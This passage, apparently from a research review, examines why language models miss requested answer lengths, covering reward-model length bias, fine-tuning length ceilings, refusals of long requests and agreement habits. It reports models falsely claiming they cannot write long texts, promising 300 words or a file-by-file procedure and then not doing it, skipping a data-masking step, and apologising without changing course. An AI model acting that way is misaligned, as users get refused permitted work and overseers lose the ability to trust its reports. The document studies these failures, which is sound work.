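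This result shows that the limits had almost no effect on the reward models' ratings, but not that the models rated the longer version higher. If all the limits were caps, as in the example that Cai and colleagues work through, a reward model that always rated the longer version higher would have scored 0%, not 50%. With equal numbers of caps and minimums, it would have scored 50%. The paper describes both kinds of limit but doesn't make clear how many of each the test included. Either way, breaking a limit barely lowered an answer's reward, so even a small bonus for length could have outweighed the penalty.

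The reward models could learn to recognise length limits. When Cai and colleagues added comparisons in which only one answer met a limit, accuracy on the length test rose quickly, but the models became worse at judging quality. The researchers then tried comparing the same answer under two versions of a request, one with a length limit and one without. The reward model had to score the answer lower under the version with the limit if it broke the limit, and higher if it met the limit. Keeping the answer the same separates the effect of the limit from the answer's quality.

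The quality tests used pairs in which the better answer was sometimes the shorter one. The new method raised the reward models' accuracy from 54–61% to 70–73%. Assistants trained on the new reward models wrote answers less than half as long as assistants trained on the original ones did, and won more comparisons. Teaching a reward model to recognise length limits therefore also reduced its length bias, at least in small models. Whether this training makes assistants keep to a requested length is a separate question.

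Few other tests isolate length limits. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a set of precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", and *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) has 444 pairs in which one answer meets several constraints and the other breaks at least one. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects 1,000 pairs from the Arena in which people's preferences conflict with length or heavy formatting, so it tests for length bias rather than whether a reward model accounts for a length limit.

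*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, suggests that reward models still give little weight to instructions. The researchers collected 842 requests with about five constraints each, and had people check which constraints each of 6,011 answers met. They kept only pairs in which one answer met every constraint that the other met, plus at least one more. They measured how well reward models ranked the answers on a scale where 1 means the correct order and 0 means no relation to it.

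The best dedicated reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with which Li and colleagues doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers. It scored only 0.133, which means it put about 57% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 0.513 on the same task. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609 when it checked the constraints one by one, and people scored 0.755.

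These scores cover all kinds of constraints, so they don't show how the Skywork model handles word limits. General-purpose models were better at checking numerical and formatting constraints than stylistic ones, and the same may be true of reward models. But if a reward model's scores depend little on whether a response follows instructions, an assistant trained on it gets little extra reward for keeping to 300 words.

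A more direct test of this explanation would be to reduce length bias without teaching the model anything about length instructions, and then check whether the model exceeds fewer length limits. Li and colleagues did the first part by keeping Qwen3-8B's answers near their original length, but they didn't report how well it followed length limits before and after training. Most of the other evidence also comes from small open models. This evidence can't explain why Claude Opus 5 usually exceeded the limit on planning briefs while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

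### Answers that are too short

Length bias cannot explain why models write too little, as GPT-4o did on a LIFEBench request for 8,192 words. A long answer would have both met that request and scored well with a reward model that favours length. Length bias also does not explain one-word answers to requests for five words.

A reward for length can have little effect on very long answers if the model never writes any during training. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when the model produces it and receives a high reward. If a model's answers range from 500 to 2,000 words, training can favour those near 2,000, but it has no 8,000-word answers to reward. Developers also limit how much a model can write during training. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, the model's answers to questions from the Stack dataset were close to that limit when training began, so they had little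 room to grow. The same model can therefore learn to write too much when asked for 300 words and still write far too little when asked for 8,000.

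## The view that training data cap the length of long answers

In 2024, language models asked for a 10,000-word article on the history of the Roman Empire typically stopped at around 2,000 words. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *LongWriter* that supervised fine-tuning was the cause, because a model's answers can be only about as long as the longest answers in its fine-tuning examples. Neither a learned preference for long answers nor imprecise counting predicts such a consistent shortfall.

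### The 2,000-word ceiling

Bai and colleagues gave eight models eight writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and asked for lengths from 1,000 to 30,000 words. Every model's longest answers averaged about 2,000 words. Token limits did not cut any of them short. The averages fell when the target rose above 10,000 words, because the models refused more often.

Models see much longer texts than this during pretraining, so the researchers suspected the fine-tuning examples. To test this, they made three training sets from 180,000 example answers, each with a different maximum answer length, and trained the base GLM-4-9B model separately on each set.

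| Longest answer in the training set | Examples kept | Longest answers the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

Raising the limit from 1,000 to 2,000 words restored only about 2% of the examples but doubled the length the model could reach. The amount of training data can't explain such a large change, so the length of the examples probably does.

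This is likely because fine-tuning also teaches a model when to produce the stop token. If a model is trained on thousands of answers that all end within 2,000 words, it gets no examples of continuing past that point. Developers also often use existing models to write the examples, which passes the same limit on to new models.

### Making longer examples

To get longer examples, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o write in parts, a method they call AgentWrite. GPT-4o first plans the piece, giving each paragraph a main point and a length of 200 to 1,000 words. It then writes one paragraph at a time, with the plan and all the earlier paragraphs in its input. This extended GPT-4o's texts from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. The longer texts were sometimes repetitive, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated them about as highly as its ordinary answers. The texts were less coherent when GPT-4o wrote each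 paragraph without the earlier ones in its input.

The researchers used this method to create LongWriter-6k, a set of 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words, and added it to the 180,000 ordinary examples. They scored length from 100 for an exact match down to 0 for an answer less than a third or more than four times the target length. On requests for at least 4,000 words, GLM-4-9B scored 0 without the long examples and 80.3 with them. Adding them hardly changed its score on requests for under 500 words.

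The trained models could write 10,000 to 20,000 words. LongWriter-6k contains fewer than 100 texts of 20,000 words or more, so the new limit also roughly matches the training data.

However, adding long texts doesn't always work. Bai and colleagues also tried 6,000 existing texts of similar length, mostly from the web, and had a model write an instruction to fit each. A model trained on these still scored 0 on requests for 4,000 words or more. The researchers attribute this to messy text and instructions unlike those of real users. If they are right, a model has to train on long answers and also learn which requests call for them.

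### Getting a similar effect from 666 examples

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, found that most of LongWriter-6k was poorly suited to teaching models to follow length instructions. About 71% of its requests did not state a length, and many answers to the rest missed the requested length. One request for 50,000 words had an answer of only 16,199. The researchers removed the requests without a stated length, then the answers that were more than about 29% too short or 60% too long, which left 666 examples.

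They trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had already been through assistant training, on different versions of the data. These are its scores on the same length scale:

| Training data | Length score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 48.9 |
| All 6,000 long examples and 6,000 ordinary ones | 52.8 |
| The 666 filtered examples alone | 70.4 |
| The 666 filtered examples and about 13,000 ordinary ones | 75.6 |

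The last recipe raised GLM-4-9B-Chat's score from 52.8 to 77.4, close to the 78.6 of the LongWriter model based on the same network. It used less than 4% as many training examples as LongWriter did, counting repeats, partly because it started with a chat model whose developers had already done the general training.

A model is unlikely to learn how to write a long story or report from 666 examples. More likely, it already knew how, and the examples changed when it stopped writing. The examples also show that having answers close to the requested length matters more than having many long ones.

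### Length volatility

A single answer doesn't show how reliably a model can write at length. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* introduced a benchmark in May 2026 that measures length volatility, meaning how much the length varies when a model receives the same request several times. It covers stories, diaries, code and other texts of 5 to 500 sections. The researchers ran each request five times and calculated the average length, the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average), and two percentages:

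variation = 100 × standard deviation ÷ average length,

accuracy = 100 × (1 − |average length − target| ÷ target), with a minimum of 0.

The table gives results for a request for 100 sections. The accuracy figures imply a target of 20,000 words.

| Model | Average words | Variation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 350 | 26.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17.0% | 2.2% |
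| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 31.6% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most consistent only because it stopped after two sections every time. LongWriter-8B wrote by far the most, but the standard deviation of its length was almost 2,900 words. Training on long examples had raised its average without making its length predictable, and some of its extra text was repetition.

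Models failed about half the time when the researchers asked for up to 50 sections, and every time when they asked for more. Some jumped from the first few sections to the last. Others stopped early and added a closing remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful", as if the work were complete.

The researchers examined the models' attention to the requirements in the prompt as a possible cause. In a 40-section diary by Qwen2.5-3B, this attention rose at the start of each new section. After about 1,500 tokens it fell almost to zero, and the text became repetitive. A model may therefore stop early because it no longer attends to the request, whatever the length of its training examples. But the researchers call this evidence correlational and list short training examples as another possible cause.

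Their remedy, GLoBo, changes the scores of tokens while the model writes and requires no training. It blocks the stop token and common closing phrases until the model reaches the last section. Once a section is long enough, GLoBo waits for the end of a sentence and then raises the score of the next section's title. If no sentence ends within about 100 tokens, it raises the score anyway.

With GLoBo, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 15,651 words instead of 445, with a variation of 14.0% and an accuracy of 78.3%. The score that a judging model gave its unstructured texts, such as stories, stayed at 86.7%. (The paper's summary says that GLoBo made the base model's answers 148% longer and 69% less volatile, but those figures match a comparison with LongWriter-8B.)

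The experiment shows that a model can write far more than its usual maximum without training on longer examples. This is consistent with Bai and colleagues' experiment, because fine-tuning data may determine where a model stops without limiting how much it could write.

### Very long requests in 2025 and 2026

The 2,000-word ceiling was still common in early 2025, when *WritingBench* (2025) found that most models wrote no more than about 3,000 tokens, or roughly 2,250 words. Some models soon wrote much more. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 9,050 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929, both within the requested range. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5,584, Grok 4 averaged 2,765 and GPT-4o averaged 1,241.

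*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 180 story prompts, 30 in each of six length ranges. The table gives the average length as a percentage of the requested length.

| Model | 1,000–2,000 words requested | 4,000–6,000 | 8,000–12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 152% | 126% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106% | 120% | 109% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 126% | 93% | 57% |
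| Gemini 3 Flash | 121% | 86% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 102% | 101% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 101% | 64% | 36% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 93% | 38% | 23% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 show no visible length ceiling in this range, but some other models do. Gemma 4 31B wrote about 3,200 words when asked for 5,000 and about 3,600 when asked for 10,000. Ministral-3-8B wrote about 2,000 words in both cases, much like the models of 2024. These figures treat the middle of each range as the typical request. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models were limited to 16,384 output tokens, which may have shortened some of their longest stories.

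Rajendhran and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 human stories, none longer than 4,000 words. If the longest example set a strict limit, the model should then have stopped at about 4,000 words. Instead, its output in the longest range rose from 88% of the requested length to 91%, or about 9,000 words, but the quality collapsed. The model also wrote four times the requested length on the shortest requests, so it may simply have lost the ability to stop.

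Reinforcement learning on the same stories improved the writing, but the model then wrote only 72% of the requested length in the longest range. That is still about 7,000 words, well above the longest example. The short examples may have pulled the length down, but they did not cap it. Qwen3.5-9B could already write long answers before the researchers trained it, unlike the base model that Bai and colleagues used.

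### Reinforcement learning without long examples

A model can also learn to write longer answers without imitating examples of them. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5-32B that had no assistant training. For each request, another model estimated a suitable range of lengths, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. An answer inside the range earned a length reward of 1, and a shorter one earned its length divided by the bottom of the range. Above the range, the reward fell gradually as answers got longer.

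The partial credit lets training lengthen answers step by step, even if the model writes no full-length ones at first. For the 3,000-word essay, a 900-word answer earns 0.33 and a 1,350-word answer earns 0.5. Training therefore reinforces the longer answer, and as the typical length rises, the model begins to produce even longer answers that can earn more. Two other rewards scored writing quality and format. The format reward penalised repetition, since a model could otherwise reach the target length by repeating nearly the same paragraph.

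The length reward rose steadily during training. On 100 writing requests, the model was rated 1,221, compared with 964 for the same base model fine-tuned on LongWriter-6k and ordinary chats. Another Qwen model judged these comparisons on overall preference, so the ratings don't measure length. The final LongWriter-Zero model was rated higher, at 1,447, but it had also trained on 30 billion tokens of books, reports and papers. The version rated 1,221 is therefore better evidence that a model can do without long examples.

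LongWriter-Zero exceeded the old length limit but often wrote too much. In *Lost in Stories*, it averaged 13,393 words for requests of 8,000 to 10,000. In the *POLARIS* tests, it came within 3% of the requested length on average for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words. When asked for 2,000 to 3,000 words, it wrote three and a half times too much and repeated itself heavily.

### When a model says the request is too long

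A model may be able to write a long text even when it refuses on the grounds that it can't. This reverses the usual mismatch, in which a model acknowledges a length instruction but fails to follow it.

A model's claim that it can't write a text in a single answer is accurate if the text would exceed the model's output token limit. GPT-4o could output about 16,000 tokens at once, or roughly 12,000 words, so it would be right to decline to write 20,000 words in a single answer. But saying it couldn't write the text at all would be false, because AgentWrite got about 20,000 words from it by having it write in parts.

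A model's claim that a requested answer is too long for one response is false if the token limit leaves enough room, as it did when o1-mini replied in LIFEBench that 8,192 words were too many. The model may still be right that it would not finish. A model that usually stops at 2,000 words would probably stop early because of that tendency, even though the token limit would let it continue.

Zhang and colleagues found that "lazy strategies", including false claims of inability, became common on LIFEBench's longest requests. They also observed refusals in a model without assistant training, so safety training can't be the only source. Fine-tuning can add to the problem, because Chen and colleagues found refusals among the example answers in LongWriter-6k. Some refusals of long requests have causes other than length. GPT-4o produced no story for 226 of the 2,000 prompts in *Lost in Stories*,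 which the researchers attribute to safety filtering.

In *LongGenbench*, Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent refusals by adding a prepared answer prompt to each task. The tasks had many small parts, such as a diary entry for every week of a year or a plan for each floor of a skyscraper. Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 8,800 words on the shorter tasks and 17,400 on the longer ones. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the same model had scored 0 on requests for 4,000 words or more, and on the volatility benchmark it averaged 350 words for 100 sections. The answer prompt may explain much of this difference, though the tasks also differed. On the shorter *LongGenbench* tasks, the model completed 94% of the parts but followed only 22% of the instructions about what particular parts should contain.

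A user who gets such a refusal can ask for the text in parts, but the parts may still be short. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) requested essays of more than 200,000 tokens in 20 parts. GPT-4o mini's essays averaged about 28,000 characters, or 1,400 per part. GPT-5's averaged about 313,000 characters, or roughly 78,000 tokens at four characters per token, which is still less than half of the target.

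## The view that agreement is a trained way of speaking

The explanations so far cover why a model asked for 300 words writes 450, but they do little to explain why it first writes "Sure, here are 300 words". One view is that the model learned this opening in training as a way of speaking. Raters like a cooperative reply and seldom count the words that follow, so training makes models sound agreeable whether or not they go on to comply.

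Suppose a rater compares two 450-word answers to a request for 300 words. The answers are identical except that one opens with "Here are 300 words" and the other with "This may run to about 450 words". A rater who doesn't count the words will probably prefer the first, because it sounds like what the user asked for. If most raters don't count, the reward model learns to score that opening higher, and preference training makes it more likely. The opening would raise the score of an answer of exactly 300 words by the same amount, so rewarding it doesn't train the model to write answers of the stated length.

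Supervised fine-tuning could produce the same habit without any raters if the example answers open this way. Developers could tell the two causes apart by counting such openings in the same model before and after preference training.

### Do people reward agreement?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) credit Sharma and colleagues (2024) with showing that assistants trained on human feedback tend to prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones, and with tracing this partly to biases in the preference data. They also cite Laban and colleagues (2024), who found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after a user asked "are you sure?"

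This work mostly concerns facts and opinions, where agreeing with the user changes the content of the answer. Agreeing to a length takes only a sentence, so models could learn the habit even more easily, but the evidence for this is indirect. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to answers that opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They might also penalize an honest warning that an answer could run long, although the test used a hedge about correctness rather than length.

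*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of undergraduates' continued engagement in a conversation, while statements about its limits predicted disengagement. By these figures, users are more likely to stay with a model that says "I'm sorry, here is a corrected version" than with one that says "I can't count words reliably". But the apologies may be a result of engagement rather than its cause, since ChatGPT usually apologises after a complaint and students who complain are still engaged.

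### Apologies that change nothing

The writer who asked ChatGPT for a chapter of 1,500 to 2,000 words got an apology and then another chapter that was too short. If apologies are a habit of speech, this should happen often, and an apology should be a poor predictor of what the model does next.

In a related test, Alnasser and colleagues had 14 models answer 210 questions, challenged the answers with lines such as "That's completely false", and collected 32,340 replies. The models apologised in 33% of the replies, but kept their original claim in 59% of those. They kept it in 65% of all replies, which works out to about 68% of the replies without an apology. A model that apologised was therefore only slightly more likely to change its claim.

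The researchers challenged both right and wrong answers, so keeping the claim was often correct and only the apology was odd. A model that apologises for a correct answer and then repeats it is smoothing over a disagreement, as this view predicts. The study doesn't show how often models apologise for a real mistake and then make it again. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 14 models, labelled all the replies, including its own. Its labels matched a human expert's for 97% of apologies but only 71% of judgements about what had happened to the claim, mostly because it is hard to distinguish keeping a claim from softening it.

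*From Apology to Action* (2026) studies what AI agents do after apologising. Pairs of agents played a game in which each could cooperate or not, and an agent could apologise, promise to do better and hand over points as compensation. In one exchange, an agent handed over no points but declared itself "fully committed" to a particular choice in the next round. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, both agents often cooperated in the round after compensation. Across all the models, however, neither compensation nor cooperative language was reliably followed by mutual cooperation, and some apologies came just before another round in which neither agent cooperated. How well a promise predicts cooperation therefore seems to depend on the model, which a single trained habit shared by all the models would not explain.

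### A promise to open files one by one

In *The Compliance Gap*, published in May 2026, Shin compared what models promised with what they did. The promises were about how the models would do a task, not how long their responses would be. The models had 50 files to check and tools for reading them, including a batch tool that could process many files in one call. An example instruction was to "open each file individually using the Read tool", without scripts or agents. Software logged every tool call, so Shin could check the models' actions without relying on their own accounts.

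The compliance gap is the rate of verbal agreement minus the rate of compliance. It was 100 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 under the default wording. The six models together agreed at least 90% of the time under that wording, but none opened the files one by one in any of the 60 sessions.

The other wordings gave very different results. For each wording, the table shows the phrase that Shin quotes and the percentage of files that each model opened individually, averaged over ten sessions.

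| Model | "check these files" | "do NOT batch read" | "deadline tomorrow" | "as a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 |

The paper doesn't print the full prompts, so it is unclear whether the prompt that produced the zeros specified how to read the files. The quoted phrase, "check these files", doesn't specify a method. If that was the whole instruction, a model that used the batch tool broke no rule, and its "yes" meant only that it agreed to check the files. But Shin describes the task elsewhere as "read each file individually", and measuring verbal agreement makes sense only if there was a method to agree to. The default prompt may therefore have combined that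 task with a neutral phrase.

The deadline column makes the first reading more likely. A deadline is a reason to hurry, yet mentioning one took three models from 0% to 100%, which is hard to explain if nothing else in the prompt changed. The prompts with a deadline may have spelled out the method while the default prompt did not.

Four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually when the prompt forbade batch reading, so the zeros in the first column don't show that models ignore a clear instruction about method. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B are better evidence of that, since they mostly or always read files in batches despite the ban. But Shin reports agreement rates only for the default wording, so the gap between what these two models agreed to and what they then did is unknown. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

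Some of Shin's other experiments also fit the idea that the default prompt left the method unclear. A single correction during the session made the models comply in all 30 default sessions. Compliance was 65% when the instruction was repeated in several places and 26% when it appeared only in a tool's description. Changing the batch tool's accuracy made no detectable difference.

Shin then removed the batch tool from three models. Compliance rose from 0% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini, and Llama went to 24%. This shows that Claude and GPT-4o mini could read the files one by one, but not that they became more willing to, because the shortcut no longer existed. In a small pilot, Shin also fine-tuned two open models on examples of correct behaviour. They chose the right tool more often but never finished the job as instructed.

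### Which procedures models follow

Shin also varied the task. Besides reading files in order, the models had to report on each file before opening the next, compare three sources before reaching a verdict, mask personal data before analysing it, or record a reason for each decision. These are the compliance rates in percent:

| Model | Record reasons | Report after each file | Compare sources | Mask personal data first | Read files one by one |
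|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 90 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 52 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 88 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shin attributes the pattern to what preference training rewards. Raters like detailed reasons, so models record them, but raters can't see the order in which a model opened its files or masked its data, so models skip those steps. The masking task offered no batch tool, and models still skipped the step in 96% of sessions, so a tempting shortcut tool can't be the whole explanation.

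The weakness is that Shin never measured the rewards. Because models write down their reasons, the paper infers that training rewards them for doing so, and then uses that reward to explain the behaviour. Chat models explain themselves at length anyway, so recording reasons may just be the task closest to their normal behaviour.

If models follow the instructions whose results raters can see, they should follow word limits fairly well, because raters see the whole answer. The explanation therefore accounts for missed limits only with the added assumption that raters could count the words but don't.

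### What readers could tell from the text

Shin also tested whether people could tell from a model's text whether it had complied. Ten volunteers read 29 sessions without the tool logs and classified each as real, false or partial compliance. Shin excluded one volunteer who knew about the tool calls. The other nine agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The model had complied in 15 of the sessions, but the majority of the volunteers recognised none of them.

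Shin takes this as proof that the text holds no usable information, but people guessing among three labels would normally get some of the 15 right. A score of zero suggests that the volunteers shared a bias towards suspicion, perhaps because they had been told to look for false compliance. They distrusted models that had complied, so the result is a warning about a different error from the one Shin emphasises.

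Six language models that judged the same sessions averaged between 40% and 53% correct, and the best reached 60%. Shin compares this with 33% for random guessing, but most of the models did no better than a judge that labelled every session compliant, which would have scored 52% because 15 of the 29 were.

### Does training make a gap inevitable?

Shin offers two theorems. The first is meant to show that a compliance gap is inevitable when training rewards only text. Write *y* for the text a model produces and *b* for its actions. The theorem has three assumptions:

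1. What the user gains depends on the actions *b*.
2. The reward depends only on the text *y*.
3. For any model that earns the highest reward, the actions can still vary when the text stays the same.

Shin derives from these that many models that behave differently earn the same top reward. A model that writes "I will read each file" and then does so scores the same as one that writes it and takes the shortcut. This part of the argument is sound, and it means that training on text alone does not favour the honest model.

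The reward doesn't favour the dishonest model either. To get from a tie in reward to a gap between what the model says and does, the last step of the proof relies on the claim that the text will drift towards promises, because the reward favours them, and the actions towards shortcuts, because they take less effort. None of the three assumptions is about effort, so this claim is a plausible guess about how training works, and the conclusion depends on it. The previous step even constructs a model that keeps the top reward and serves the user better.

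If the variation in a model's actions includes sometimes skipping the procedure, the third assumption also excludes from the start any model that always does what it says. The theorem therefore shows that text-only rewards permit a gap between what a model says and what it does, but it doesn't show that they cause one. Shin's own results fit the weaker claim, since the same models complied 97% of the time when the task was to record reasons.

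The second assumption matters little for length. The reward depends on the text, so it can also depend on the text's length. The reward models that Cai and colleagues tested mostly failed to account for length. This leaves an assistant with the same lack of incentive, but developers can fix the cause without access to any hidden record.

### A word count is not hidden

The second theorem says that no reader, human or machine, can detect the compliance gap from text alone. It rests on the data processing inequality, a result in information theory according to which processing a signal can't add information about its source. Shin splits a model's actions into the part that the text predicts and a remainder:

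remainder = *b* − E[*b* | *y*],

where E[*b* | *y*] is the best prediction of the actions for someone who has read the text. Shin assumes that the remainder is statistically independent of the text. It follows that no judgement based on the text says anything about the remainder.

The theorem is close to true by definition, because readers can't use the text to predict what can't be predicted from it. It doesn't establish how large that unpredictable part is. If honest and dishonest sessions read differently, a careful reader could catch most of the broken promises and the theorem would still hold.

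With a length instruction, the remainder is zero because the "action" is the number of words, which the text fixes completely. If *g* is the rule for counting words, then *b* = *g*(*y*), the best prediction is also *g*(*y*), and the remainder is *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*) = 0. Shin acknowledges this special case in a remark on the proof, and writes elsewhere that for a limit of 400 words "a word counter settles the question". A reader can check from the text whether an answer has 300 words, but not whether a model opened 50 files.

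The theorem could apply to one kind of length claim. When a model writes "I have counted the words and there are exactly 300", it makes one claim about the text and another about what it did. A word counter can refute the first. The second is about counting, a procedure like opening files one by one, and a user who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model counted badly or didn't count at all.

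### Agreement and length in the same answer

A direct test of this view would record whether the model acknowledged the length instruction in each answer and whether it followed it. If agreement is only a habit, the model should miss the length about as often when it acknowledges the instruction as when it doesn't.

The WISE test from *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* comes closest to testing this view, but openings such as "Here is" were too rare to compare answers with and without them. An opening like "Here is the answer" would have used half of an eight-word allowance, and the models nearly always left it out, so the habit is not automatic. They also missed many targets without such an opening, so agreeing first is not necessary for a miss.

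Acknowledging an instruction can even cause a model to break it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a test that bans a certain letter, and in 46 of Claude Opus 4.7's 146 failures, the model broke the ban by restating it in words that contained the letter. Similarly, restating a tight word limit uses up some of the allowed words.

On longer answers, restating the limit might help instead, because the number would then appear in the model's own text, closer to the words it is about to write. Researchers could test this by starting half of a model's answers with "Here is an answer of 300 words:" and half with nothing, then comparing the lengths. Shin's finding that a repeated instruction works better is only loosely related, since the repeated instruction came from the user and concerned method rather than length.

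*When Thinking Fails* (2025) uses a prompt that asks for the acknowledgement at the end. The model receives the instruction, its earlier reasoning and a draft answer. It must write "Yes" or "No" on whether the draft meets every constraint, then repeat the draft unchanged or revise it. For a length instruction, this order is better than a promise at the start, because the model can check text that already exists. A "Yes" above a draft of the wrong length would be a false claim that the model could have avoided by counting the words correctly.

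### Whether models can predict their own behaviour

"Here are 300 words" is also a prediction, because the model writes it before the text it describes. If models were good at predicting their own behaviour, a false prediction would look more like dishonesty.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran models through nine tests of behaviors such as giving in to pressure, misusing tools and lying. They then asked the models to predict the results, and scored each prediction by its correlation with the true rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation.

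| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" on the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, on the same questions | 0.35 |
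| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models had some information about how AI assistants behave, but almost none about themselves in particular. Asking other models about a model's behavior was more useful than asking the model itself. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no more accurate about themselves than much smaller models were.

The errors also tended to flatter the models. For behaviours where a high rate was harmful, models estimated their own rate at 15 points below their estimate for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure in any subject, but it did so at rates that varied by subject.

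None of the nine tests involved length. If the same pattern holds for length, a model that says it will keep to 300 words is describing what a good assistant would do, with a slight bias in its own favour. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before the training.

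*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with older models. In one experiment, the researchers asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, and to supply the right answer. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they were clearly able to answer.

In a more favourable result, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that models' ratings of the effort a question needs and of their own ability help predict whether they will answer correctly, even after accounting for question and answer length. The two findings may be compatible. A model can recognise a hard question without knowing anything special about itself, because hard questions are usually hard for other models too. Similarly, a model might recognise that 8,192 words is a difficult request and still be unable to say whether its next answer will exceed a 300-word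 limit.

Researchers have also asked models to predict response length. *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling* (2023) added a request for a length estimate to ordinary prompts, and concluded that the models had an overall understanding of the answer they were about to write. Dong and colleagues later found only weak correlations between such estimates and the true lengths. Neither study's prompts set a length. Researchers could instead test predictions of compliance by setting a limit of 300 words and asking models for the chance that they will meet it. If models estimated 90% and complied half the time, their agreement would at least be an error that researchers could measure and train against.

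### Promise, forecast or stock phrase

"Sure, here are 300 words" can be false in three ways. It is a false promise if the model has better information about the coming length but states a different number. It is a mistaken forecast if it reflects the model's best estimate and that estimate is wrong. It is a stock phrase if no estimate affects the sentence and the number is only copied from the request.

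The wording of an apology doesn't show whether it is a habit. *Chatbot apologies* (2025), a philosophical paper, gives an example of boilerplate that would fit after any error ("I apologize if my previous response was unclear"), but also examples that respond to what went wrong. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) distinguishes rote apologies from empathic ones, which dwell on the harm, and explanatory ones, which describe how the mistake happened. It notes that chatbots' apologies have no fixed script and can look empathic or explanatory. A detailed apology for a short chapter may therefore be as habitual as a bare "sorry".

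GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the requested number as its word count even after a warning not to, which looks like a stock phrase. Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking wrote "Perfect!" after tallying its draft and reaching the wrong total. Because the tally supports the claim, this looks like a counting error, provided that the written working reflects how the model reached that claim.

Models refused requests for thousands of words far more often than requests for short texts, which is hard to explain if all agreement is a stock phrase. However, they may have learned to decline large numbers as another habit, without estimating how much they could write. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same large target before and after training that enables it to write at that length. If its refusals depend on an estimate of its ability, it should refuse less often after the training, whereas a habit might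 not change.

Another test would be to tell a model that its last ten answers to 300-word requests averaged 450 words. If its agreement is a forecast, it should shorten its answer or warn that it may run over. If it writes "Sure, here are 300 words" as before and produces another 450, its agreement probably doesn't depend on any estimate of length.

*How Much is Left?* shows that probes can read a rough estimate of the coming length from a model's activations, but the model may not be able to put that estimate into words. To establish a false promise, researchers would have to show that the model gives the accurate figure when they ask in some other way, for instance after training that rewards correct forecasts, and that it still promises 300 words to the user.

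Training may change a model's ability to state a rule separately from its ability to follow it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned to avoid certain ingredients when writing about dishes. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while its ability to list the rules it was following fell from 0.48 to 0.16 on a five-point scale. This is the reverse of the failure with length instructions, where a model states a limit and then exceeds it.

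## Whether training on length removes the failure

The explanations differ most on whether models lack the ability to stop at a requested length or only the incentive. One way to test this is to reward a model for answers of the right length, without giving it an outside counter, and measure how much it improves.

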